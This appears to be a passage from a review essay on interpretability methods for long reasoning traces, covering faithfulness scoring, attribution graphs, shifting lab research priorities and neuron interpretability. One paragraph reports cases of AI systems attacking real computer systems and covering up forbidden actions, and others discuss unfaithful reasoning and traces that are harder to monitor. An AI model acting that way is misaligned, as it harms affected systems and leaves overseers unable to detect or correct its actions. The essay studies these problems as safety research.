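The paper's numbers may not be reliable. It claims a gain of 5.4 points on AQuA, but its own results show a gain of 3.3, and a later table swaps the results for AQuA and HLE-Bio.

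The selection rule seems to help. Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy was 75.5% with the full rule, 69.0% with replacement effects alone and 65.5% with entropy alone. This somewhat supports choosing targets by what happens when the text changes.

CIE-Scorer traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and used about half as much memory. This reduction was enough to run all four datasets on one 80 GB GPU. But if memory use grows with the square of trace length, halving it allows traces only about 1.4 times as long.

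I am wary of treating the distance as direct evidence of a gap between what the model wrote and what it computed. Human annotators labelled the solutions using visible signs of unfaithful reasoning, and the researchers trained CIE-Scorer to give small distances to solutions labelled faithful and large ones to the rest. CIE-Scorer also derives its representation of the written reasoning from the model's activations. It may therefore have learned which activations accompany reasoning that looks unfaithful to a reader. The paper tests classification accuracy, not whether changing the traced features changes the answer.

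### Units between a token and a whole trace

Both methods trace tokens and then summarise the results for each step. Another option is to train features on longer stretches of text from the start, as Der and colleagues did with turns of a conversation.

If features trained on sentences were as sparse as theirs, with about 500 nodes per sentence across four layers, a trace of 200 sentences would have 100,000 nodes, compared with 2.6 million for ordinary features. The number of possible edges would fall from about 1.2 trillion to 1.9 billion. That is still far too many to read, but few enough to compute and prune, and the graph would cover the whole trace at once.

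Such a graph could help researchers choose where to look more closely. It might show that a feature for "this result looks wrong" in sentence 90 influences a feature for "try another method" in sentence 94. Researchers could then resample both sentences and use ordinary features to find the digit that looked wrong.

The two levels might not agree. The turn-averaged features reconstruct individual tokens very poorly, so a researcher couldn't simply split one into token features. An edge between two sentences might also combine information that attention moved directly with influence that passed through newly written tokens, and resampling would have to separate the two. The evidence for these features is also preliminary. In the June *Circuits Updates* (2026), which includes this work, Anthropic asks readers to treat the contents like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

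### Where research effort has moved

Two leading interpretability teams have turned away from seeking complete descriptions of how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven co-authors, describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to what the team calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now works on problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures its progress empirically.

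Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It said it used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that is likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at several levels of abstraction, which could include units larger than features.

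Anthropic already needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it in training and in use, and anticipate how training will affect future models. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led the models to act this way.

Another reason is that reading a model's output and reasoning trace may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude result doesn't show that the model leaves out important steps when it does write out its reasoning, but it gives readers less reason to assume that they are all there.

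This trend affects the two halves of the combined method differently. Resampling can score only the sentences a model writes. If a model does in one forward pass what used to take a paragraph, it writes fewer sentences to score, and more computation goes into each one. More of the computation then has to be explained with attribution graphs, though these would also take less compute to build on shorter traces.

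Graphs seem better suited to investigations than to monitoring. A monitor has to check huge numbers of outputs quickly, and a probe can do this with a few calculations on activations the model has already computed. An investigator looking into one serious incident can generate millions of tokens of rollouts to find the decisive step, and spend several days reading a handful of graphs.

### The case for more work on circuits

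A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not whether the model used it. A graph gives a possible path from that information to the output, which researchers can test by intervening on it. Connections between features may also have practical uses. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* includes a post by Goel, Kauvar and Turner whose title reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. So some work on connections continued at Anthropic while the team's priorities were changing.

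In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, made the more ambitious claim that a model's own neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both fox faces and the fronts of cars, a mixture that had looked arbitrary. Cammarata argues that the neuron detects pointy objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

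In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% of them have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is roughly 90%, counting the two directions of each neuron's activity separately.

In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers this important work but points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Some interpretability researchers were much less impressed than the enthusiasts at OpenAI. In the Hindustan Times article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised a different concern: even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, they can't easily rule out that it does something else in combination with other neurons.

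If Cammarata is right, circuit tracing could use neurons as its nodes, as ADAG already does. Researchers wouldn't need to train a transcoder for every model, and the graphs would no longer contain the error nodes that come from imperfect transcoders, which are a large obstacle to reading them.

Tracing neurons instead of transcoder features wouldn't solve the problem of trace length. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and most of them can have some activity on every token, whereas the transcoders discussed earlier have around a hundred active features per token. A 5,000-token trace would have about 1.5 billion neuron activations before pruning, roughly 3,000 times the number of feature nodes. The problems with attention and sampling would also remain.
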